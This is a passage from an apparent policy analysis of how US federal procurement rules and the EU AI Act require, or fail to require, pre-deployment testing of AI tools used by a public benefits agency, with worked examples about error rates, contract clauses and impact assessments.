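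Agencies may instead let the vendor do the testing "when most appropriate". They must then monitor the testing closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, "if practicable". The benefits agency could combine the two approaches by giving the vendor one set of closed claims and keeping another hidden. If the tool did much better on the vendor's set than on the hidden one, the agency would have reason to distrust the vendor's figures.

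The rules are weakest for updates. OMB encourages but does not oblige agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short.

The contract an agency uses can limit the testing it can require from a vendor. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help draft plans for reducing the damage from natural disasters. Officials told GAO that they couldn't meet their deadlines with a new contract, so they used an existing one. This limited the AI terms they could add, and they could not require the vendor to carry out testing after the award. FEMA has since retired the tool. The contracts GAO examined predate M-25-22, but agencies now have, if anything, more reason to buy through existing contracts because OneGov makes it so cheap.

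OMB appears to have left both memos unchanged up to December 2026. The White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, includes both and no replacement for either. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as M-26-04, adds separate contract terms for language models. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the Department of Homeland Security's revised directive took effect in September and follows M-25-21 on sharing code and models. The directive also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, and a critic quoted by Wilkinson complained that these waivers have no expiry date. But the waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's own conditions for waiving a test should still apply.

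### Whether OMB should prescribe more

The best argument for leaving the wording loose is that federal agencies use AI for very different work. An error rate of 5% might be tolerable in a tool that sorts incoming post but indefensible in one that recommends stopping someone's benefits. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, told GAO that well-defined universal tests for AI do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. Unlike OMB, a benefits agency also knows which mistakes harm claimants most and how often its caseworkers make them without AI.

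The administration also wanted speed. When the White House (2025) released the memos, it quoted Greg Barbaccia, of the federal chief information officer's office, who blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in the government's adoption of AI.

An agency can comply with M-25-21 by running a trivial test. Suppose the programme office runs ten closed claims through the drafting tool, finds no mistakes and records that the tool performs well. A tool that gets one claim in ten wrong has about a 35% chance of passing that test with a perfect score. The memo does not clearly rule such a test out, and an office in a hurry has good reason to prefer it to a test of 500 claims that takes several weeks of caseworkers' time.

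Flexibility is also hardest on agencies that lack expertise, which may choose a weak test without realising it. All five agencies in GAO's study reported limited access to specialists such as data scientists, and all five had difficulty choosing test methods. Officials working on a tool for veterans' benefits claims said they struggled even to set effective criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise.

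The 2024 purchasing memo tied risk assessment to a NIST framework, but agencies may now write their own performance standards. Goodman expects this change to hinder the development of good measurement methods, because the government no longer uses its buying power to demand them. If she is right, the lack of agreed tests is both a reason for the loose rules and partly a result of them.

Variety is a good reason for OMB not to impose one pass mark on every agency, but it is not a reason to exempt agencies from choosing their own. OMB could require each agency to write down its metric, threshold and sample size before testing, explain those choices, and record the result. The benefits agency could still decide that 3% of wrong recommendations is acceptable, but it would find it harder to justify raising the limit to 8% after the test. M-24-10's rule on disparities worked in roughly this way,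 requiring a comparison but leaving the details to the agency.

### The file on launch day

Before caseworkers start using the drafting tool, the benefits agency should record it as a high-impact use and document how it has carried out the minimum practices, in case OMB asks. It needs some evidence of pre-deployment testing, but OMB doesn't prescribe a form, so either a spreadsheet of 500 marked claims or a one-page note about ten claims would count. It also needs a risk mitigation plan, a plan for discontinuing the tool if it performs badly, and a signed impact assessment with the reviewer's comments. The agency should also be able to show that it has trained its caseworkers and arranged for monitoring, human oversight and appeals.

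If M-25-22 covers the contract, the contract must contain the testing terms. The memo also requires the tool to have an authorisation to operate, which is a security approval and provides no evidence that the tool's recommendations are right.

A claimant will see little of this, because OMB requires agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses and summaries of any waivers, but not their impact assessments or test results. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether AI material is a federal record depends partly on whether an agency relies on it in making decisions. Test outputs that supported the launch probably qualify. But even an auditor may find only part of the evidence, because agencies may destroy "intermediary" records once they have created the record that follows. An official might put the individual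 drafts in that category as soon as someone has written the summary.

The public chatbot may need much less documentation. If the agency concludes that the chatbot is not high-impact, M-25-21 requires neither a pre-deployment test nor an impact assessment, and the only required testing is whatever the agency found practicable when it compared the bids.

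## United States: information and access the vendor must give

M-26-04, the memo on language models that OMB issued in December 2025, covers the public chatbot, though M-25-21 may not. It applies to any language model an agency buys, whatever the planned use, except national security systems and models under a free open-source licence. The memo tells agencies what information to get from the vendor. GSA's contract clause, which followed in 2026, adds a right for the government to run its own tests. Both carry out an executive order on political bias in AI, which explains much of what they cover and leave out.

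### The two principles

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. It restricts agencies to language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", which OMB reproduces in its memo.

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when a user asks for factual information or analysis. It must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its responses "in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in its outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

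Truth-seeking matters more to the benefits agency, because a student who asks about help with rent wants a correct answer. But neither the principle nor the memo sets a maximum error rate. All language models get some facts wrong, so either no model complies or nearly all do, depending on how strict the reading is.

The neutrality principle is hard to test for a different reason. It prohibits developers from intentionally encoding judgments, and a test of a model's answers can't show what its developer intended. According to an analysis in Lawfare, models amplify whichever views are most common in their data, so a model can lean one way without anyone deciding that it should. The exception for judgments that users can readily see also makes neutrality partly a disclosure rule. A vendor can comply, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the order, by disclosing the system prompt (the standing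 instructions that a model receives before each conversation), specifications or evaluations. This is a sensible concession to what vendors can do, but it lets them comply without changing the model's answers.

The order uses "unbiased" in a narrow sense, since both principles concern facts and ideology and neither mentions people who get worse treatment or more errors because of their age, sex or ethnic group. A drafting tool could be politically neutral and still make more mistakes on older people's claims. The order therefore does not restore the comparison between groups that OMB dropped when it replaced M-24-10.

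### Four requests, none of them a test

The memo is drier than the order. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observed that it reads more like instructions for handling high-risk contracts, and that "woke" appears in it only as part of the order's title. In every solicitation for a language model, OMB requires agencies to request four things:

- An acceptable use policy, which the developer usually writes, describing appropriate and inappropriate uses.
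- A model, system or data card. OMB expects these to outline the essential information about the product, and notes that they often include a summary of the training, the known risks and scores on benchmarks.
- Resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides.
- A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough.

The policy and tutorials explain how to use the model. The feedback channel is useful only after someone has received a bad answer. The card is the only item likely to contain test results, but the developer ran those tests itself, on a model not connected to the agency's benefit regulations. Large developers already publish most of this material for all customers, so an official could probably assemble the file for the chatbot in an afternoon.

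OMB also requires agencies to "obtain sufficient information" to determine whether a model complies with the principles. This is firmer than the duty to request documents, because an agency would not meet it if the vendor failed to respond. However, each agency decides what is sufficient. An agency can also use the disclosures to compare bidders if the solicitation lists them as an evaluation factor. The benefits agency could, for instance, give more credit to a bidder whose card reports errors on questions about public services than to one whose card reports only general benchmarks.

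### What an agency may ask for on top

An agency may ask for more if the four items aren't enough. OMB suggests in a footnote that public-facing models, which would include the benefits chatbot, may call for this.

Some of the optional requests concern how the developer built the model, including the steps it took to keep answers factual, the system prompt, the kinds of output its filters restrict, and its red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs. Agencies may also ask about development work outside the United States and about changes made to comply with any other government's regulations. Read literally, other governments include US states as well as the European Union.

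An agency may also request the results and methods of the vendor's bias evaluations. OMB gives the example of paired prompts on political topics. The agency may request benchmark scores too, for bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy on ambiguous versus straightforward questions. That last comparison would be useful to the benefits agency, because claimants often leave out the fact that determines the answer. For example, someone who asks "can I get help with rent?" may not mention being a student.

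These are still the vendor's own tests. OMB doesn't tell agencies to make vendors run new evaluations, so a vendor with no results on ambiguous questions can truthfully say so.

The remaining requests may help more with testing because they concern tools. An agency can ask for features that let it add its own instructions or make a model cite its sources, and for software that compares outputs across models. The benefits agency could use that software to put the same 200 questions about housing support to two finalists and see where their answers differ. An agency can also ask a reseller or integrator to disclose any filters, prompts or further training it has added to someone else's model.

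### How firmly the memo binds

OMB says agencies should identify the relevant disclosure requirements as "material to eligibility and payment" so that an agency can terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a failure to comply. But a vendor that provides an honest card with poor scores has met the disclosure requirement, and the agency still has to decide whether the scores are good enough.

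OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. This makes little difference to the benefits agency, since none of the tests discussed so far needs them.

Agencies don't have to apply the memo to models they acquire under a free open-source licence. OMB says only that they "should" establish procedures to check such models against the two principles and M-25-21 before use. The practical reason is that nobody is selling the model, so there is no vendor to sign a contract. But the result is odd, because an agency that downloads an open model has better access for testing than any customer of a closed one, and also has the best reason to test, since it has no vendor to hold responsible.

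Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and before exercising an option to extend at the latest. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, two years after its issue, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. It gives no expiration date for the executive order, and terms already in a contract would presumably also remain in force after the memo expires.

### The Energy Department goes further

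An agency can ask for much more than OMB's minimum. The Energy Department's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026), issued on May 8 to implement M-26-04, requires AI systems to undergo "validation testing for accuracy, bias, security vulnerabilities, and operational robustness" before operational deployment. The requirement also covers uses that are not high-impact. If the Energy Department bought the benefits agency's chatbot, the department would have to test it.

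M-25-21 requires agencies to finish an impact assessment before deployment, but Energy Department staff must normally finish theirs before issuing the solicitation, when it can still influence what they ask for. The department's solicitations should state minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance, and require bidders to submit a plan for testing and reducing bias.

A contract clause attached to the letter requires the vendor to evaluate its system for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias" and verify every year that it still complies. If the vendor fails to fix a problem in time, the department can withhold payment on the affected work. The clause also defines neutrality in a testable way. By default, a system must not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint, regardless of the developer's intent.

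The letter doesn't specify who runs the validation test, how many cases it needs or what counts as a pass. The vendor must run its bias evaluations on "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", but this wording doesn't make clear who writes the questions. The department sees the methods and results of these evaluations only if it asks for them.

The letter covers only purchases in which AI is a predominant function. It excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories. The department says that applying the policy to research is complex and that more guidance will follow.

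### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA's clause, 552.239-7001, can apply to many more purchases because so many agencies buy through GSA's contracts. GSA released the first draft on March 6, 2026, during a dispute between the government and Anthropic. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) says that the president and the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that GSA had removed the company from its contract programmes. The draft gave agencies a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose", a condition Anthropic had objected to. GSA dropped that licence from its second draft in June and has since signed a new OneGov agreement with Anthropic.

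In *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA invited comments on the June draft until August 3. It issued the final text as a class deviation at the end of September, and the text became mandatory on October 19. The table compares the March, June and final versions on the points that affect testing. The March entries come from GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The June entries rely mainly on Jenner & Block and on Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and the final entries on Will.

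| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | No manipulation in favour of dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | Example removed; GSA lists ways a slant can enter, such as training data and system prompts | Neutrality wording removed; vendor must prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Effort required | "Commercial efforts to ensure" compliance | "Ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" |
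| Government's own automated assessments | At any time, with benchmarks it need not disclose | Kept; government discloses benchmarks only if it cites bias as grounds for adverse action | Right kept |
| Documents on testing methods | On request, from existing documents | On request, with an exception for trade secrets | On request |
| Notice of harmful model changes | Within seven days of identifying the change | Same, or as soon as practicable if the change is unplanned | Within seven calendar days |
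| Suspension | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | Same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Contracting officer sets a cap in advance | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

The vendor's obligation became stricter in June and then much looser in the final text, which requires the vendor to use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model to respond to factual questions and prioritise accuracy. This sentence omits the executive order's plain requirement that a model "be truthful". If the benefits agency found that its chatbot got the question about student rent wrong one time in twenty, it could show a breach of this duty only by arguing that the vendor hadn't made reasonable efforts. That is difficult for a customer that knows little about how the developer trained the model.

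By contrast, the agency can now suspend the chatbot at any time, without first identifying a performance issue. It can therefore act on a bad test result to protect claimants, though that result may not be enough to recover any money from the vendor.

The government may not recover much money in any case. GSA capped the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs, the costs of taking a system out of service, at 25% of the order's price. The cap is $100,000 on a $400,000 order, but prices under OneGov can be very low. If the clause applied to an order at Google's promotional price of $0.47, the cap would be about 12 cents.

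The seven-day notice is also weaker than it looks because, under both drafts, the period began when the vendor identified the harmful change, which could be well after the change went live. Claimants might receive worse answers until the vendor noticed, and then for another week. By contrast, the Energy Department requires written notice before material changes that are reasonably likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety.

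GSA's provision on replacement models may be more valuable to a buyer. In the March draft, GSA asked vendors to use reasonable efforts to give agencies access to both the new model and the old one before withdrawing the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. According to Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the final clause still combines notice of changes, access to the successor model, and tests by the buyer. Zava recommends the same structure to private companies. During such a period, the benefits agency could run its 500 closed claims through both versions and look at the cases where the new one does worse.

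According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature, if government data goes into or comes out of the model. It expressly includes document and productivity tools that use language models. The June draft had excluded models embedded in common products such as word processors, so the AI office assistant that caseworkers might consult about a claim is now much more likely to be covered.

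GSA planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule on November 6, 2026, through Refresh 34, one of the periodic updates to the schedule's standard terms. Contracting officers can decide whether to add it to other existing contracts.

### The argument over the wording

Vendors objected mainly to being responsible for models they don't control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government vendors, told GSA that contractors who only operate or integrate a model generally cannot guarantee its neutrality, as Will reported. Palantir wanted the whole rule withdrawn and argued that GSA has no independent authority to make a rule for the entire government. PSC (2026), another contractors' group, said the obligations passed down to developers of open-weight models would be unworkable and asked for a phased timetable.

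GSA conceded much of this. The clause now binds subcontractors only if they handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had requested. Prime contractors no longer have to impose the foreign-control rules on suppliers of fully open models, whose developers publish the code and data as well as the weights. The exception doesn't cover models with only open weights.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, and its coalition partners called the neutrality wording technically infeasible, poorly defined and vulnerable to political misuse. They said GSA used the terms "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" without explaining how developers should implement or measure them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, made a related criticism of the executive order, which makes a company's access to contracts depend on the agency's own definition of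 the two principles.

They were right about measurement, because if nobody has said how to measure a standard, a vendor can't show that it has met it and an agency can't fairly terminate a contract for missing it. When GSA cut most of the wording, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded with "Hallelujah". She told Will that the changes reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was, although the executive order limited what GSA could do.

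GSA still asks for documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", but it no longer lists the principles, so a vendor has to find them in the order. GSA can also assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", as before. This worries Corynne McSherry, the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. She supports testing for bias but doesn't know what that phrase means, and fears that it could become a pretext for rejecting models whose content officials dislike.

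Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks the final clause leaves less room for political pressure than the drafts did, though still some. That seems right for the vendor's duties, but the broader power to suspend leaves more room for pressure, because an official who dislikes a model's answers can now suspend it without pointing to a performance problem. M-26-04 also remains in force, so agencies must still write the neutrality principle into their contracts even if GSA's clause omits it.

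### The right to test

The clause's most useful provision for pre-deployment testing is the government's right to run its own automated assessments. Under the March draft, the vendor would have to support such assessments by providing tools and interfaces for running the government's benchmarks automatically on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and the government could keep its questions secret.

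This avoids the main weakness of sending evaluation data to the vendor, which M-25-21 allows, because the vendor never sees the questions. The right also covers the configured product that claimants will use. The benefits agency could run its 500 closed claims through the drafting tool overnight and have a script compare each recommendation with the correct outcome. A script can't easily tell whether a paragraph of the chatbot's advice about rent is right, so caseworkers would have to read at least a sample of its answers.

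However, no agency has to use this right before launch, after an update or at any other time. For the drafting tool, the duty to test comes from M-25-21. For a chatbot that is not high-impact, the agency could request and receive the four items, sign a contract that includes GSA's clause, and open the service to the public without testing it on any questions about benefits. This would comply with both M-26-04 and the clause.

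The right to assess a model unannounced might encourage vendors to keep their models accurate even when agencies don't use it. But vendors will take the threat less seriously if agencies never carry out an assessment. The agencies in GAO's study had too few specialists and struggled to choose test methods, so many will probably not use the right unless someone makes them.

OMB or GSA could do that with fairly little work by requiring at least one assessment of each configured system before launch, and another whenever a replacement model becomes available. Agency staff would need to write the questions and check the answers, and a small office might reasonably ask for help with both. The Energy Department has already used an ordinary procurement letter to make testing before deployment a condition for the AI systems the letter covers.

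## European Union: the provider's own assessment and the public authority's impact assessment

Under the EU's AI Act, the main duty to test falls on the provider, the firm that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name. The public authority that uses the system, the deployer, receives the provider's figures and writes an impact assessment. For the benefits agency's drafting tool, which counts as high-risk, the Act is stricter than the US memos in one respect, because the vendor must set a pass mark before testing. But the duty does not apply yet, and for some systems it will not apply until 2030.

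### What applies now

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including benefits and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators blamed the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervisory authorities.

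The omnibus postpones only the rules on classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. It amends some provisions on conformity assessment but sets no new starting date for them or for registration, so both began to apply in August 2026. This probably has no practical effect, because no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

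Other parts of the Act already apply, including bans on certain practices (since February 2025) and duties on developers of general-purpose models (since August 2025). Since August 2026, the provider of a public chatbot has also had to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI. None of these rules requires anyone to measure whether the chatbot's advice about rent is correct. If the benefits agency were in an EU country and launched its drafting tool today, the AI Act would not require a test, although data protection and equality law would still apply.

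If a provider sells a high-risk system before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The omnibus kept this deadline from the original Act.

This grace period covers a type and model of system, not each copy, according to a recital in the omnibus (an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but does not bind). If a vendor sells its drafting tool to one city in November 2027, it could sell the identical tool to the benefits agency in 2029, and neither the vendor nor the agency would have to comply until August 2030.

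A significant change in a tool's design ends the grace period early. The omnibus doesn't define "significant change", but replacing the tool's language model with its successor would probably count. A vendor therefore has a reason to describe a new model as a routine update, or to keep selling an old one.

Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argued that they only gave Brussels more time. That is fair about testing, since the omnibus leaves the articles on testing and accuracy unchanged. However, it makes two changes that matter to a public buyer, one on sensitive data and the other on help from the original vendor.

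### What the provider must test

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to manage the system's risks throughout its life, including through testing. The provider may test at any point during development, but must test before selling the system or putting it into service. It must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose.

The most useful words in the article are "prior defined", because they require a European provider to decide what counts as good enough before it sees the results, whereas OMB lets an agency decide afterward.

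The Act doesn't explain what a probabilistic threshold is. A sensible reading is a limit on how often the system may fail, with an allowance for chance. The vendor of the drafting tool might, for example, commit to showing with 95% confidence that the tool gets fewer than 3% of recommendations wrong. On 500 closed claims, the tool could make at most eight mistakes, because a tool with a true error rate of 3% would do that well by chance less than one time in twenty.

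But the provider chooses both the metric and the threshold. It could set its limit at 10% if it was prepared to defend that figure as appropriate for benefit claims. Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who decides, and before the sale that can only be the provider. The provider must consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, which for housing support would presumably include disabled claimants.

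A provider may also test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before selling it, alone or with a prospective deployer. The agency could therefore join the vendor in testing the tool on live claims, following the testing plan that the Act requires for such trials.

The rules on bias mainly concern data. Under Article 10, the provider must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and suit the people and setting for which the provider intends the system. This should rule out testing the drafting tool only on claims from young salaried tenants in the capital.

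Article 10 is hard to apply to language models because the vendor of the drafting tool may have bought access to another firm's model and never have seen its training data. If a developer uses no training techniques, only its test data have to meet the standard. It is unclear whether this lighter rule covers a firm that writes instructions around a model someone else trained. Either way, the benefits claims used for testing must be representative, and that matters more to the agency than the text the model's original developer collected from the web years earlier.

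A provider can examine its data for bias without comparing error rates between groups. The Act comes closer to requiring that comparison in its documentation rules. The technical documentation must cover the system's accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends it to be used, and the instructions must report performance for such groups "when appropriate". A provider could hardly complete the technical documentation honestly without breaking down its results by group. M-25-21 no longer requires anything similar.

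Comparing results by age or sex is fairly simple, but EU data protection law gives special protection to information about ethnic origin, religion and health. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, in a new Article 4a that already applies. The benefits agency could use it to check whether either of its systems gives worse results to people from a particular ethnic group, but only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be good enough. It would have to restrict access to the data and delete them once it had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended, whichever came first. The article does not require deployers to look for bias.

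Another condition in Article 4a forbids passing the data to other parties or giving them access to it. The agency could run the comparison itself, but it apparently couldn't rely on the article to send the vendor claims labelled by ethnic origin, even though the vendor has the legal duty to examine its data for bias.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life but sets no figure. Recital 74 links the level to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, which is reasonable but leaves the required accuracy largely undefined. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but no benchmark is compulsory.

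The provider must at least declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The benefits agency would receive a figure with every high-risk product and could compare bidders, but it would still need to read how each metric is defined, because "96% accurate" could mean that the tool's recommendations matched senior caseworkers' in 96% of claims or that it copied 96% of dates correctly from the forms.

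The public chatbot escapes all these duties as long as it gives only general information about benefits, because it is then not high-risk.

### Conformity assessment and the missing standards

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body. For the other uses in Annex III, including benefits and asylum, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", which involves no notified body.

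*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to verify that its quality management system complies with the Act. The provider must then examine its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements, and check that the system's design and development match that documentation. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, it must also draw up a declaration of conformity, attach the CE marking and register the system.

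None of these steps requires a new test. The provider reviews the results of the tests it ran under Article 9, so the assessment can't be much better than those tests. If the provider later makes a substantial modification, it must repeat the assessment. A planned update that the original assessment covered does not count as a substantial modification, so a provider that expects to change models every few months has good reason to describe those changes in advance.

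Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. They are supposed to specify what words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" mean. Providers don't have to follow them, but once the EU has published a standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

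The standards are very late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them in May 2023. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. One standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

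A quality management standard covers how a vendor organises its work, such as who signs off a test and where the records go, but not whether a 3% error rate is acceptable for housing support. The unfinished standards may not settle that either, because they must apply to recruiters and police forces as well as benefits agencies. They could still help a great deal by specifying how to draw a sample or report uncertainty. The duties will begin on 2 December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready, and a provider with no standard to follow will have to justify its own methods.

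### What the public authority must do

Deployers' duties mostly concern the system's use. According to the Commission's summary of Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. They must also manage the data they put in, report risks and incidents, and tell people when AI assists in a decision about them. Monitoring could well reveal a high error rate, but only after claimants have received decisions. The Act doesn't require deployers to test the system before launch.

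Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that a public authority must also register itself in the EU database of high-risk systems, select the system and record its use before that use begins. Mishcon de Reya notes that the authority may not use a system the provider has not registered. This check is useful because a caseworker's manager can get a yes-or-no answer in a few minutes. However, registration means only that the provider has declared that the system complies.

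Except in policing, migration and border control, the provider's entry also includes the instructions for use. Members of the public should therefore be able to find a benefits tool's declared accuracy, which claimants in the United States cannot expect to find.

The authority's largest written task is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which it must complete before first using a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies and to private firms that provide public services, except when the system is for critical infrastructure. *Article 27* lists six items that the assessment must include. The table shows what the benefits agency might write for each.

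| Item | Example for the drafting tool | Does it require a test? |
|---|---|---|
| The processes in which the authority will use the system | The tool drafts a recommendation, which a caseworker accepts or changes | No |
| How long and how often the authority will use it | Every new housing claim for two years | No |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Tenants, students, disabled claimants | No |
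| The specific risks of harm to them, taking the provider's information into account | Wrong refusals for people with irregular incomes | No; the provider's figures are enough |
| Human oversight, in line with the instructions | A caseworker opens the whole file before refusing a claim | No; a description is enough |
| What the authority will do if the harm occurs, including complaints | Suspend the tool and review recent refusals | No |

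The agency could complete all six items without running the tool. A test would help most with the fourth, because the agency can identify irregular incomes as a risk without one but can't tell whether the tool gets 2% or 20% of those claims wrong. For the fifth, it could plant errors in some drafts and see whether caseworkers notice them, though the Act doesn't require either test.

In similar cases, the authority may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. This helps a small town without specialists, but the provider may then supply both the test results and the analysis of what they mean for local people. The authority can also refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, and must update the information if circumstances change.

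The agency then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results, using a questionnaire template. The AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, must develop the template, but the Act sets no deadline. The agency doesn't have to wait for a reply before launching the tool, because the notification isn't a request for approval. A summary of the findings also goes into the EU database.

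According to the law scholar Gill-Pedro, the Commission's original proposal for the Act did not include the assessment. The Parliament added it, and member states in the Council then opposed it. Critics complain that the final version does not require meaningful engagement with stakeholders. Gill-Pedro is more hopeful and sees the assessment as a critical means for member states to protect fundamental rights. It could become one if a national authority sent back assessments whose fourth item contained no evidence, but none of the six items requires a deployer to provide any.

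### When the authority becomes the provider

In the example so far, the benefits agency bought a finished drafting tool from a vendor. It might instead take a general-purpose chatbot it already subscribes to, write instructions for assessing housing claims, and connect it to the case database. It would then have an eligibility tool that no firm had sold it.

Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system, expressly including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The benefits agency would have to set thresholds, test the tool against them before putting it into service, write the technical documentation, assess its own conformity and attach a CE marking. It would also have to do its impact assessment as the deployer.

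An organisation also becomes a provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system or puts its own name or trademark on one. Public bodies often like to put their name or trademark on systems, though a contract can allocate the duties differently in that case.

It can be hard to tell when an agency has changed the purpose of a general-purpose product. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, observes that the intended purpose and risk classification of general-purpose systems can be harder to discern. The benefits agency's case seems clear, since the agency itself wrote the instructions for assessing claims. It would be less clear if caseworkers simply began pasting claims into the chatbot with their managers' knowledge.

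The original provider has to help the new one. The omnibus spelled out that this means supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing and validation. A breach can now lead to a fine. This duty would put the benefits agency in a stronger position than an American agency, which has to negotiate its access.

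However, the original provider's duty to supply documents and test access disappears if it "has clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Any cautious vendor of a general-purpose chatbot will be tempted to specify this. If the agency then makes such a change, it would have all the duties of a provider without the right to those documents or test access, and it might also be in breach of the vendor's terms.

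Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components, including AI models, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. If the benefits agency has become a provider, this should apply to its supplier too, which may help a little. But a supplier that doesn't want its model used for benefits can refuse to agree, and the agency's only sensible response is to choose another product.

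An agency that goes further and retrains the model on its past claims is unlikely to also become the provider of a general-purpose model, which has separate duties. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* refers to Commission guidance of July 2025 on when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the test as whether the modification uses a third of the computing power that went into the original, and a benefits agency is unlikely to come near that.

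### What the developer of the model owes

Articles 53 and 55, which the omnibus did not amend, set out the duties of developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 53, the developer must document how it trained and tested the model and give that documentation to the authorities on request. It must also give firms that build the model into their own systems the information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

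If the benefits agency only uses a finished tool, this information goes to the vendor, and the agency sees whatever the vendor passes on. If the agency has built the tool itself and become the tool's provider, the model's provider must give the information to the agency. It includes the tasks the model can perform, its acceptable uses, its technical format and, where applicable, the data used to develop it. The authorities can ask for detailed evaluation results, but Article 53 doesn't entitle the agency to them.

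Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risks, to evaluate them and carry out adversarial testing (red teaming). The tests are meant to find very large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks. A model could pass all of them and still misread the rules on student rent.

The Commission points developers to a voluntary code of practice for these duties. According to the European Parliament briefing, following the code does not give developers the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models.

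### The model clauses for public buyers

Until the high-risk duties begin, a contract is the obvious way for a European authority to secure a test. A group of public buyers supported by the Commission has published model contractual clauses for buying AI, updated in 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version commits the supplier to many of the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation and accuracy. The benefits agency could use it today to gain a contractual right to much of what the law will require in December 2027.

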